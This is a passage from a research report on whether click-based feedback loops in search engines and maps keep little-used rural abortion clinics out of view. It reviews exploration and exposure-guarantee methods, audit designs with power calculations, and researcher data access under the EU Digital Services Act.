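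The company would overstate the gain if it compared a boosted clinic with its neighbor on the same map. The map has room for only three listings, so every extra showing for one displaces another. If the clinic later gained 40 showings at the neighbor's expense, the difference between them would be 80, and the gain would look like 0.8 instead of 0.4. Comparing separate areas avoids this error.

The size of the boost matters too. A clinic in fourth place may need a certain number of clicks to overtake the listing in third. A boost that falls just short would have no lasting effect, but a slightly bigger one might keep the clinic on the map for years. So the company would have to test several sizes, because a single average could hide both outcomes.

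Stored clicks also complicate the test. Google's Navboost system keeps 13 months of clicks, so clicks from a boost in January could still raise a page's score in December. This delayed effect might disappear when the January clicks expire, whereas a loop would have produced new clicks to replace them. The test should therefore run for well over a year to distinguish the two.

A listing may stay up after a boost because the extra exposure revealed that it was better than its score had indicated, or because exposure raises scores regardless of quality. To find out which, the company can check the boosted listings that people saw and mostly ignored. If these fall back while the well-liked ones stay up, the scores are responding to quality. If they stay up too, exposure itself is raising the scores. Either result would show that low exposure had been holding some good listings down.

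The hardest problem is the shortage of searches. In a county with five relevant searches a month, a listing needs 20 months to collect 100 showings even if it appears every time. A test in one such county could not produce a clear result, but a test across 200 of them would have 1,000 searches a month to draw on.

### What happened when Google boosted little-watched videos

Google has run a similar test on short videos. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes live experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms, which has billions of users. The platform reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few positive reactions. Once a video reached a set number of positive reactions, it lost access to these slots and had to compete with everything else. The researchers counted how many videos did well after that point, so the boost could not inflate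 the result.

After three months, 48% more videos had passed 10,000 positive reactions than in a comparison group without reserved slots. The increase was 51% at a million reactions and 54% at ten million. Apparently, many videos could appeal to a large audience but had been shown to too few people to find one.

The experiment does not measure loop gain, because the researchers counted successful videos and not the later showings that each extra showing produced. Part of the effect also came from creators. The researchers found that the gap in early successes kept widening because creators in the group with reserved slots went on to make more successful videos. A clinic that gets more patients might likewise extend its hours, but unlike a video, it can serve only people within traveling distance.

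The design of the experiment may be more useful for clinics than its results. Companies usually test a change by showing it to some users and not to others. This fails for exploration, which means recommending untested videos, because both groups draw on the same videos. When people in the test group discover a good video, the software uses their reactions to recommend it to everyone. The comparison group therefore benefits without having to watch untested videos as the test group does. Su and colleagues note that ordinary tests of exploration often show no effect or a negative one, so a company that relied on them might abandon something that works.

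They solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, one group of 5% of users saw only 5% of the videos, and another group of the same size saw only a different 5%. They also kept all of a creator's videos in the same group. The share of videos has to match the share of users, because 5% of users could not explore the whole collection thoroughly enough to change it.

*PinEqualizer* (2026), which describes the exploration system at the image-sharing site Pinterest, points out that people who can see only a small part of the collection don't have a normal experience, so this design can't accurately measure how exploration affects them. The design suits local services better because geography already divides the clinics and most of the people who use them. A company could therefore treat whole regions differently without hiding anything from anyone. The test groups would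 mix mainly near regional borders and at clinics that draw patients from several regions, such as the one in Fayetteville.

### Correcting clicks for position

A company can also weaken the loop by changing how it interprets the clicks it already has. For example, it may have shown two listings 1,000 times each, one usually in a place that 70% of people look at and the other in a place that only 20% look at.

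| | Higher place | Lower place |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who looked | 700 | 200 |
| Clicks | 140 | 50 |
| Clicks per showing | 14% | 5% |
| Clicks per person who looked | 20% | 25% |

The higher listing seems almost three times as good when measured by clicks per showing. But among people who looked at each listing, a larger share clicked the lower one. If the software uses this corrected figure, a low position no longer counts against a listing, which removes one of the links in the loop.

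To make this correction, the company has to know how many people look at each position in the results. It can find out by occasionally swapping results at random, as researchers did on Google with a browser extension. Ordinary records would mislead the company. At Thumbtack, they made position seem much more important than random swaps did, so a correction based on those records would have favored low-ranked professionals too much.

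Even a rough estimate can be better than none, according to a simplified analysis by Gupta and colleagues, who use this kind of correction in their work on academic citations. By their formula, if 20% of people look at a place, any estimate between about 11% and 100% leaves less bias than making no correction. But a rough estimate may not put the listings in the right order. If 30% of people looked at the lower place in the table, the true rate for the listing there would be about 17%, and the original order would have been correct.

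Corrected figures are also noisier for listings that few people see. The 140 clicks in the table are consistent with a true rate between about 17% and 23%, and the 50 clicks with a rate between about 19% and 33%. If the two listings were equally good, a gap this large between their corrected figures would appear by chance about one time in six. With only 100 showings and 5 clicks, the lower listing's true rate could be between 8% and 56%. Gupta and colleagues show that this happens because the correction divides by the chance that someone saw the item, which magnifies random variation most where that chance is small.

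The correction is useless for a listing that never appears, because the listing has no viewers and no clicks, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The mathematical guarantee in the paper by Gupta and colleagues requires every item's estimated chance of exposure to be above some minimum. A company could enter a tiny made-up chance to avoid dividing by zero, but the listing would still have no clicks to correct until someone saw it.

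### Looking for the loop in existing records

Experiments take time, but a company already has years of records it could use. It could group regions by the number of clinics within a given distance and compare how often searches from each region returned a clinic. Mejova and colleagues lacked this control for local supply, so they couldn't tell whether the maps exaggerated scarcity. Following the same regions for several years would show whether any gap grew.

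A growing gap could still have causes other than the loop. If a clinic's clicks fall in March and its rank falls in May, the lost clicks may have lowered its rank, but the clinic may also have cut its hours in February, which would explain both. Comparing regions with equal supply assumes that they are alike in everything else that affects rank, which is rarely true. If a technical fault happens to hide some listings for a month, the company can use the accident to check whether they return to their old positions afterward.

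Long-running control groups would provide better evidence. Many platforms already keep a "holdout" group of users who do not receive design changes, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide by researchers and industry and policy experts. It proposes that platforms run such groups continuously for at least 12 months, publish combined results, and let an independent auditor check them.

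An ordinary holdout group would probably not reveal the loop suspected for clinics. Its members would still see rankings based on everyone else's clicks, so a clinic that dropped because other users ignored it would drop for them too. The company would need holdout regions where engagement doesn't affect how local services are ranked. If clinics gradually disappeared from maps in ordinary regions but stayed visible in the holdout regions, the loop would be the most likely reason.

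#### Separating people's tastes from the recommender's influence

In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to detect loops from a single snapshot of people's ratings, without an experiment or history. They treated the observed ratings as people's true preferences plus the ratings that the recommender caused. The recommender based its suggestions on earlier ratings, some of which it had also caused, so the observed ratings are the sum of a series like the 100, 40, 16 and 6 extra showings in the boost test. The researchers worked backward from that sum to the original preferences.

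The researchers tested the method on data whose history they knew. It flagged 4% to 5% of ratings as affected on Jester, a collection of jokes that people had rated without a recommender. On two film sites that use recommenders, it flagged 28% to 38% (MovieLens) and 27% (Netflix). But the method also seems to flag ratings for other reasons. It flagged 22% of ratings on one beer site and 12% in a set of food reviews, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that beer drinkers may simply agree about features such as alcohol content.

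They also used the Music Lab data, where the score was 11% for one group and 15% for another. They say that only the second group saw download counts, but this may be mistaken, because some participants in both versions of Music Lab saw them. The two groups add up to exactly 14,341 people, the combined total for both versions, so they are probably the version with songs in random order and the one that sorted them by downloads. If so, the higher score reflects the stronger influence of a ranked list, which would make it more relevant to search.

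The method rests on five assumptions. The most important ones are essentially that the recommender's effects are limited and die out, as they do when the loop gain is below 1, so the method can't detect a runaway loop. It also needs people who rate many items and items with many ratings. Sinha and colleagues left out films with fewer than 50 ratings on MovieLens and fewer than 100 on Netflix, but a typical person searching for a clinic might visit one and rate none.

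#### A second copy that learns from random results

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) offer a cleaner comparison in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*. They define the effect of feedback as the difference between a recommender that learns from reactions to its own suggestions and a copy that learns from reactions to random ones. A search engine could approximate this by shuffling the results for a small share of searches and training a second copy of its software only on data from those searches.

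Without this comparison, a platform that sees a narrow set of results cannot tell whether feedback caused it. The researchers recreated a simulation in which Chaney and colleagues had found that repeated training made people's choices more alike. The copy that learned from random data made recommendations even more alike, so feedback could not have been the cause. In another simulation, based on MovieLens ratings, feedback did make recommendations more alike.

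Krauth and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't need random results for everyone. The platform can calculate how likely the recommender was to show each item, and give more weight to reactions to items that it rarely shows. In the basic version, a reaction to an item with a 1% chance of appearing counts 50 times as much as a reaction to one with a 50% chance. In one simulated comparison, the full method reduced the average squared error of the predictions by 9%. The copy with random data was still more accurate in most cases.

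The correction assumes that showing an item to one person does not change how others react to it at the time, that people's reactions stay the same over the period, and that every item has some chance of reaching every person at some point. A clinic could violate all three. It may run out of appointments, it may get worse as it loses patients, and a distance limit may keep it off some maps permanently. The researchers have tested the method only in simulations.

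### Showing people a few untested results

If some listings have no clicks because nobody has seen them, the obvious remedy is exploration. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, propose a simple form of it for search engines. The software ranks established pages by popularity and puts pages that nobody has seen in a separate list, in random order. It then fills the results page from the top, taking each result from the random list with 10% probability and from the popularity list otherwise. The researchers suggest always taking the first result from the popularity list, since people often expect a particular result there.

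One experiment tested partly random ranking on a website of jokes and quotations, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw the items strictly in order of popularity. For the other group, the site inserted unseen items in random order below the top 20. The share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group, even though most of the items on the site were not very funny. Each group's popularity ranking developed only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

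In simulations, exploration helped most when it was limited to pages that nobody had seen. Giving every page the same chance of promotion wasted many of the random slots on pages that people already knew. Established pages lost some visits, because each promoted page pushed others down. When the average page got 1,000 visits a day, ranking by popularity alone worked well and exploration was unnecessary, but it made a large difference when the average page got about one visit every ten days, which is close to the situation of a listing in a thinly populated county.

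But those simulated pages belonged to a community with 1,000 visits a day in total. A county with five relevant searches a month has far fewer chances to test different results. If a neglected clinic had a 10% chance of appearing in one of the map's three places, it would be shown once every two months on average and need almost 17 years to reach 100 showings. The company would also have to restrict the random list to businesses that provide the service, or it could promote obscure crisis pregnancy centers.

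#### Exploration on large platforms

A more selective method gives extra chances to items the software is uncertain about. The software ranks each item by a score drawn at random from the range of plausible ones, rather than by its best estimate. A familiar video might get a score anywhere between 14% and 16%, and a new one anywhere between 5% and 25%, so the new one sometimes ranks higher. As the software learns more about the new video, the range narrows and the experimenting stops.

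Su and colleagues tested this on their video platform for six weeks. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. Part of this gain may not carry over to other services. The researchers suggest that users of short videos like new material, but being new is not a reason to prefer a clinic.

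They also ran the reverse test, hiding a random part of the collection from some users for four weeks. Satisfaction fell roughly in proportion to the share of videos hidden, and the loss grew over time. This suggests that a larger choice of videos keeps people happier, though the researchers warn that the benefit could level off.

Pinterest has evidence over a longer period. Its researchers measured the value of new content by removing it for one group of users and removing the same amount of randomly chosen content for another, which kept the two collections the same size. *PinEqualizer* reports that the short-term losses from exploration were smaller than the long-term gains from users who stayed with the site.

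Video platforms measure success by whether people keep using them. A better map of clinics would hardly change how often anyone uses Google, so a search company has less commercial reason than a video platform to pay for exploration. A video platform can also try a new item on millions of people, many of whom would enjoy it.

Even on a large platform, the choice of people for the trial matters. According to *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), which describes an experiment on a short-video service, systems that choose items to suit each user can fail to find the best audience for an unusual item, which then never catches on. The paper argues for starting from the item and looking for the people most likely to want it. For the clinic in Fayetteville, those people would be searchers in places like Joplin, where it is the closest option. If the search engine used the clinic's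 extra showings on people with five closer clinics, it would get few clicks, and the software might treat the low count as a lack of demand.

### Guaranteed exposure

A platform can also guarantee each listing, or each group of listings, a minimum amount of exposure. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) shows the benefits and drawbacks with a small example. A platform has 210 users, and 200 of them like one mainstream creator best. The other ten strongly prefer a niche creator, who also appeals somewhat to half of the 200. Almost nobody likes a third creator. The platform shows each user one creator, and creators usually leave if they get less than about 10% of the exposure.

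If the platform gives everyone their favorite, the niche creator gets 10 of 210 showings, or 4.8%, and probably leaves. If she does, the ten users who preferred her get something else, and their satisfaction drops from 0.9 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table shows how much would be lost under two kinds of guarantee, calculated from the preferences in the paper. One guarantees every creator 12% of the exposure. The other guarantees exposure in proportion to how much users like a creator's work, and is just strong enough to give the niche creator the same 12%.

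| | Immediate loss of satisfaction | Niche creator | Unpopular creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | None | Probably leaves | Leaves |
| 12% for every creator | 16% | Probably stays | Probably stays |
| In proportion to relevance | 4% | Probably stays | Leaves |

Three quarters of the 16% loss comes from showing people the unpopular creator, and linking the guarantee to relevance avoids most of that. Even then, users are no better off in total. The ten niche users gain about as much as the others lose, because the platform still has to show the niche creator to some people who would rather see someone else. Whether the guarantee is worthwhile depends on how much weight the platform gives to the people who would otherwise have nothing suitable.

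Guarantees involve less of a trade-off for local services, because a company can show a rural clinic to rural searchers without taking anything away from people in a city. The trade-off returns if the clinic needs more patients than its area can supply. The company also has to estimate relevance, and if it does so from past clicks, a neglected clinic looks irrelevant and receives only a small guarantee.

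The software can meet a guarantee over time rather than on every results page. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a method that adds a bonus to a listing's score in proportion to how far the listing has fallen behind its target. Suppose the target is 120 showings in a year. After six months the listing should have about 60, and if it has only 40, the software raises its score until it catches up. The bonus makes the most difference in searches where the listing was already a close match, so searchers lose little. In a county with only five searches a month, however, a listing can be shown at most 60 times a year, so no bonus can get it to 120.

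Some methods reorder results to favor unpopular items without guaranteeing any of them a fixed amount of exposure. In simulations by Holzleitner and colleagues, the more effective of two such methods promoted everything except the most popular items, which together received 80% of all use. Both methods had a noticeable effect only at high settings, which favor unpopular items more strongly and give less weight to users' predicted tastes.

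### Searching farther away, or using an official list

For local services, two simpler remedies do not depend on engagement. One is to widen the area that the map covers. If a distance rule kept the Fayetteville clinic off Joplin's map, a larger radius would have brought it back, regardless of how many clicks it got.

A larger radius also brings in more competitors. Doubling it quadruples the area, and the country has more than three crisis pregnancy centers for every abortion clinic. Without a check on what each business provides, the wider search could add mostly centers, and the map would still show only three places. A better rule might be to keep widening the search until the map includes at least one confirmed provider. In cities, the search would not need to widen because people would already have one nearby. The map should show the distance clearly, or someone may choose a clinic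 she cannot reach.

The other remedy is to take the names from an official directory, which can include providers that have never received a click. Election offices would be the easiest case because every address in the country falls under one, usually a county office but in some states a city or town office. A search engine could match the searcher's address to the right website with little need for ranking. Medicare's register seems to play a similar role for nursing homes when AI assistants search the web.

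Somebody has to keep a directory accurate, because an outdated listing could send a person 70 miles to a clinic that has closed. A directory compiled only from web searches would also leave out the clinics that search engines miss. Some clinics may not want to be listed publicly, particularly where they expect harassment.

The studies of exploration measured gains and losses on live websites, but this report has no comparable figures for a wider radius or a directory. A company could get them by introducing either one in randomly chosen areas first, then counting calls to clinics and asking searchers whether they found care.

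### Are little-used listings worse?

The main objection to all these remedies is that listings often have few clicks for good reason. Most new web pages are poor, as Pandey and colleagues acknowledge, and a search engine that promotes them wastes people's time. Popularity contains real information too. In *DPR*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) added increasing amounts of data from randomly chosen items to a coat recommender's training data. Its accuracy rose at first but eventually fell. The researchers suggest that some of what a recommender learns from popularity is useful, such as which styles are in fashion.

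Low use may instead reflect low exposure, as it did for the physics papers in the citation example by Gupta and colleagues. The video experiment supports this more directly, since many little-watched videos went on to succeed without further help. But either explanation could be true of a particular listing. A neglected clinic may be excellent or terrible, and a platform can't tell which from clicks until enough people have seen the listing.

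Whether neglected listings are worth testing depends on how many people will benefit. Suppose people click an established listing 15% of the time. A search engine shows five neglected listings in its place, 100 times each. People click one of them 25% of the time and the other four 5% of the time. The trial produces 45 clicks where the established listing would have produced 75, a loss of 30. After that, the better listing earns ten extra clicks for every 100 showings, so it makes up the loss after another 300. A city might reach that point in a week. A county with five searches a month would need more than eight years to run the trial and another five to make up the lost clicks.

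By this calculation, exploration is hardly worthwhile exactly where the loop would do the most harm. But the calculation gives every click the same value. If the neglected listing is the only clinic within reach and it replaces a dentist on the map, a searcher gains a great deal and loses almost nothing. So a company can show the clinic without waiting for clicks, once it has checked that the clinic is open, licensed and provides the service.

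Such checks matter more for medical care than for jokes or videos. People can dismiss a bad joke in seconds, but a bad clinic can injure them, and they may not be able to judge its quality from the listing. The case for promoting little-used providers is strongest when someone has already confirmed their quality in another way, and weakest when the platform is using the extra exposure to test quality.

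More exposure also can't create appointments. A small clinic that is already full would answer more calls and turn more people away. Even a perfect map would not have shortened the 308-mile trip from Lubbock to Fort Worth. If an area has no clinic, a search engine can at most show this clearly and list the nearest one.

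## How can outsiders test for the loop?

Researchers outside Google can collect results pages, count reviews and find out which clinics are open, but they can't give a clinic extra exposure or read its click records. If they gathered this data for long enough, they could look for changes that a loop would cause but fixed scarcity would not.

Nobody appears to have followed the whole loop in an underserved area, for clinics or any other service. According to Mauro and colleagues, only the companies that recommend places have the technical and legal means to observe such a loop in full.

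Outsiders have studied parts of the loop separately. The clinic audit by Mejova and colleagues recorded search results but not visits. The Florida study *Measuring Healthcare Accessibility and Resilience for Smart and Connected Rural Communities* combined a list of health facilities with monthly visits from January 2018 to April 2021, estimated from mobile phones, but did not include search results. A test of the loop would need search results and visits for the same places.

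### What the loop predicts

| What researchers watch | If scarcity is fixed | If there is a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Results for existing clinics while supply stays the same | The gap between areas stays the same | The gap widens until the loop settles |
| A clinic after a temporary surge of patients | It returns to its old place | It stays higher for longer |
| A new clinic | It appears as quickly as elsewhere | It takes longer where few people search |

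A widening gap would be the clearest sign of a loop, but a constant gap would not rule one out, because the loop may have stabilized before the study began.

A surge of patients could reveal even a settled loop. It might come from a newspaper article about the clinic or a temporary closure of another clinic in the region. But if the gain is low, the effect would fade within a few rounds. Researchers would also have to keep watching for longer than the 13 months that Navboost stores clicks.

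Reviews stay online for much longer, so a clinic that gains 30 reviews during the surge may keep a better place on the map even without a loop. In a loop, the better place would bring in more patients, so new reviews should keep arriving faster than they did before the surge. If they arrive at the old rate, the extra exposure has probably not led to more use.

A new clinic's slow start is weaker evidence. A lack of data can delay a new listing even if low exposure doesn't reduce the clinic's use, in which case there is no loop. A new rural clinic may also have so few competitors that it immediately gets one of the three places on the map.

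### A study that runs for years

To audit the map, researchers could send it the same queries from the same places every month for five years. For each open clinic within, say, 100 miles, they would record whether the map showed it and in which position. Tracking each clinic would show when one lost its place to another, which a count of clinic results would miss.

The researchers would need a list of clinics that does not come from search engines, with the date each one opened or closed. They should also record every clinic's reviews, opening hours and business category, since a change in any of these could move its listing up or down in the results.

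A useful comparison would be between a thinly populated county and a mid-sized city that are both 70 miles from the nearest clinic. A rural county and a big city are harder to compare because they differ in both the supply of clinics and the number of searches. There should be enough suitable places, since Mejova and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of US counties had no abortion clinic in 2014. If low use lowers a clinic's ranking, the ranking should fall over time in searches from the county but not in searches from the city.

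That comparison works only if Google keeps separate engagement records for different areas. Otherwise, the researchers would have to compare clinics that serve small populations with similar clinics that serve large ones.

Events during the study could act as natural experiments. For example, an algorithm update may suddenly give a clinic more exposure for a reason unrelated to how many people use it. If there is a loop, the clinic should collect reviews faster and continue to rise in the results. The update in the fall of 2019 might have allowed such a test, but the audit ended about ten weeks later.

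### How many places would it need?

Suppose the researchers want to detect whether the number of clinic results changes by 0.2 less in underserved areas than in comparison areas. A difference of that size would arise if one underserved place in five lost a result while the comparison areas stayed the same. The number of places they need depends on how much the change varies within each group. If the standard deviation is 1, the calculation is:

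places in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 (80% power). The study needs 784 places across the two groups.

The table shows the smallest difference that earlier audits could have detected if the researchers had split their locations into two equal groups and measured a change over time. It assumes the same standard deviation.

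| Audit | Locations | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion ads, 2022–23 | 435 | 0.27 |
| Abortion clinics, 2019–20 | 467 | 0.26 |
| Election offices, 2022 | 786 | 0.20 |
| Local news | 3,141 | 0.10 |

Several audits were therefore roughly large enough, but none ran long enough. The amount of data would also be manageable. Ten queries a month from 784 places for five years would produce about 470,000 results pages, a third of the 1.39 million that Mejova and colleagues collected for their study of ads.

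But the standard deviation of 1 is an assumption. If it were 2, the study would need 1,568 places in each group, or 3,136 in total, which is almost every county in the United States.

The formula also assumes that the places are independent. Ten towns around one clinic may all lose it from their maps at the same time, so they provide less information than ten towns in different regions. If the researchers used ten towns per region and the changes within a region had a correlation of 0.2, they would need 2.8 times as many places, or about 1,100 in each group.

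The small number of abortion clinics also limits the data, no matter how many towns researchers search from. At the time of the 2019 audit, 33 states had ten or fewer. Researchers could get more data by including other scarce services, such as addiction treatment. This would also make it easier to measure use, because tracking phones to abortion clinics could endanger patients.

### Building a comparison region

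When an event affects only one region, there may be no other region similar enough to compare it with. Researchers can then use the synthetic control method, which compares the affected region with a weighted average of unaffected ones. They choose the weights so that the average matches the affected region as closely as possible before the event, then use the average to estimate what would have happened without the event.

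In this invented example, a storm closes a clinic in region A for two months, and the clinic then reopens with the same staff and hours. The numbers are clinic results per week.

| | A year before | Just before | A year after reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Region B | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Region C | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| One third B and two thirds C | 10 | 12 | 11 |

Region A lost four results, but the weighted average also fell by one, so the storm's estimated effect is a loss of three. Because the supply of clinics is the same as before, this lasting loss would be consistent with a loop in which the clinic lost its place on the map because it had no patients for two months.

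The Florida study used similar weights to estimate how Hurricane Michael, which struck in October 2018, affected visits to health facilities. The researchers chose the weights so that the comparison counties matched the affected one from January to September of that year.

The method assumes that the event did not affect the comparison regions. If patients from region A went to region B during the closure, region B's clinics may have gained reviews and risen in the results, which would make region A's loss look too large. The method also assumes that nothing else changed in region A at the same time, but a hurricane may also drive away the people who would have searched for the clinic.

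The weighted average must also match the affected region over a long period, since a match at only two earlier points could easily be luck. Some places have no good match. If the weights are positive, including any place with clinic results would raise the average above zero, so only other places with no clinic results could match Joplin.

To judge whether a loss of three is unusual, researchers can apply the same method to each of the other regions as if the storm had hit there. If the method often finds equally large effects in those regions, the result for region A is weak evidence that the storm had an effect.

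Mejova and colleagues' study of ads used a version of this method that works when states change their laws at different times. It required a long enough record before each change and similar states that had not changed their laws, which left only four states to study. Because the data were weekly, two brief changes in South Carolina's law did not show up in the data, as neither lasted for most of a week.

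Synthetic control also needs an event with a known date, so it is little help with a slow decline that began before anyone started collecting data.

### What could mislead researchers?

Google makes thousands of minor updates a year, and a large one could easily hide a loop. When the clinic results improved in the fall of 2019, searches from states with few clinics gained 0.54 more results than searches from other states, almost three times the difference the proposed study is designed to detect. Comparison areas don't solve the problem if an update helps one group more than the other. A sudden jump suggests an update and a gradual change suggests a loop, but many small updates could also produce a gradual change.

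Simulated locations are another possible source of error. The audit's software set the location of each search by changing part of the web address. Mejova and colleagues checked that this worked by searching for things like pizza from several places. But the searches imitated a desktop computer, and a phone may give Google a more precise location.

None of the searches came from a logged-in user, which prevents one person's search history from affecting the results. The lack of logged-in users matters less for a loop that operates across strangers, but real users may still see different pages.

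The audit might affect what it measures. Ten queries every Monday add up to about 43 searches a month. In a county with only five real searches a month, the program would make almost 90% of all searches, without ever clicking on anything. If Google counted these searches, a clinic that real users liked could appear to be ignored. Google probably filters out much automated traffic, and it had given Northeastern University permission to run the searches, but it is not publicly known whether Google excludes them from its ranking data. Researchers could check whether the audit has an effect by searching more often from some randomly chosen places than from others.

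Lists of providers can be badly incomplete. The National Abortion Federation's website listed 294 clinics in 2019, while the Guttmacher Institute had counted 808 in 2017. Counts also depend on the years a list covers. The Florida researchers found 1.50 health facilities per 1,000 rural residents when they combined lists from several years, but 1.02 when they counted only the facilities in the 2018 visit data. A researcher who switched between these kinds of lists during a study could mistake the difference for a change in supply.

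Holding supply constant also has a drawback. The Florida study cites research linking low patient numbers to later closures of rural hospitals. If a loop drives a clinic out of business, researchers who exclude areas with closures will lose their strongest example. It would be better to keep these areas and check whether the clinic's exposure fell before its patient numbers did.

Patients may also stop visiting a clinic for reasons unrelated to search. Since the Supreme Court's 2022 decision, more people have obtained abortion pills through online appointments. A rural clinic could lose patients even though abortion care had become easier to get.

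### What data from real users would add

A browser extension can record what people see and click when they search from their own accounts and locations. People can also donate their search histories, which may go back years. A history usually contains what someone searched for and opened but not the other results on the page, so it can show changes in what people open more easily than changes in what they are shown.

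Searches for scarce services are too rare for most volunteer panels. Americans made an estimated 3.4 million searches for abortion clinics in 2015, or about one for every 100 people. At that rate, the 1,065 people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment with AI summaries would make about 11 such searches a year, perhaps two of them from rural areas. Researchers would need roughly 9,400 rural volunteers to record 100 such searches a year.

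Researchers could still use a smaller panel to check whether simulated searches produce the maps that real people see. They could also ask participants what they did after a search that returned few results, which would help measure how often people give up. Neither an audit nor Google's click records can show this directly.

In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes automated collection, donated data and access to company records as complementary. She led the writing of a British report that recommends clearer guidance on automated collection and, eventually, legal protection for researchers who do it in the public interest.

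### Access to company records in the European Union

The most useful data would be Google's own records of how often it showed each listing, in which position, and how many people clicked it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to request such data. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large (more than 45 million users in the EU), including Google Search, Bing and Google Maps. The Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

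Article 40 of the act provides several routes:

- Regulators can demand the data they need to check whether a company is complying with the act (Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces this part of the text).
- Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a company directly for data that is already publicly accessible.
- Researchers can apply to a national regulator for approval to obtain data that is not public.

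Testing for the loop would require either the data access given to approved researchers or a regulator willing to run the test itself. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, the data available to approved researchers can include histories of personalized recommendations and internal documents. Researchers studying clinics could request weekly data on how often each listing was shown and clicked, and its average position, broken down by the searcher's region. Google would also have to explain how it uses engagement in ranking, because the records alone might not show why a listing fell.

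*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, sets out the conditions for data access. The regulator decides on requests for Google's data because Google's European business is based in Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that the data is necessary for studying a "systemic risk" in the EU.

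Researchers from outside the EU can apply, but these rules would not let them study Joplin. They could instead study searches for doctors in rural Spain and argue that results that make medical care harder to find are a risk to public health. Even if they found a loop there, Google might rank clinics differently in the United States.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, sets out the detailed rules. It requires companies to document the data they provide and to give access through suitable technical means, such as a secure system in which researchers can analyze sensitive records. Secure access could be important for rural areas, where a weekly count may describe only one or two people and a company might otherwise withhold it for privacy reasons. Regulators have 80 working days to check an application and prepare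 a request to the company, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*, and the company can then ask for changes.

So far the system has produced little. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for social media data. In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on search engines that regulators had not yet approved any, according to a summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). She also said that researchers understand the data held by search engines much less well than that held by social media companies. Companies have to publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but she described the existing ones as superficial.

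Some regulators are only starting to contact researchers. Slovenia's regulator planned an information event for December 2, 2026, and national guidelines for 2027 (Hunsky, 2026, *AKOS*).

Access to public data is further along but uneven. According to Bruns, X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. The Commission has fined X, and in July 2026 gave it six months to carry out a plan to improve transparency and researchers' access, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

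### Other countries and companies' risk reports

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the government the power to create a similar system, but Boutopoulou explains that the government still has to settle the system's governance, funding and technical design. The power covers research into online safety, and it is unclear whether research into the visibility of rural clinics would qualify. In the United States, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but it is not yet law.

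The European act also requires very large services to assess the risks they create and to publish their assessments. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) compare how 12 services dealt with four topics: guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. The comparison does not cover regional differences in how visible services are, though individual companies may still discuss them. Anyone can check in Tech Policy Press's public library of reports, which includes a 2026 assessment for Google Maps. The library's search finds only exact words, so checking would take several searches with terms such as "rural", "remote" and "regional".
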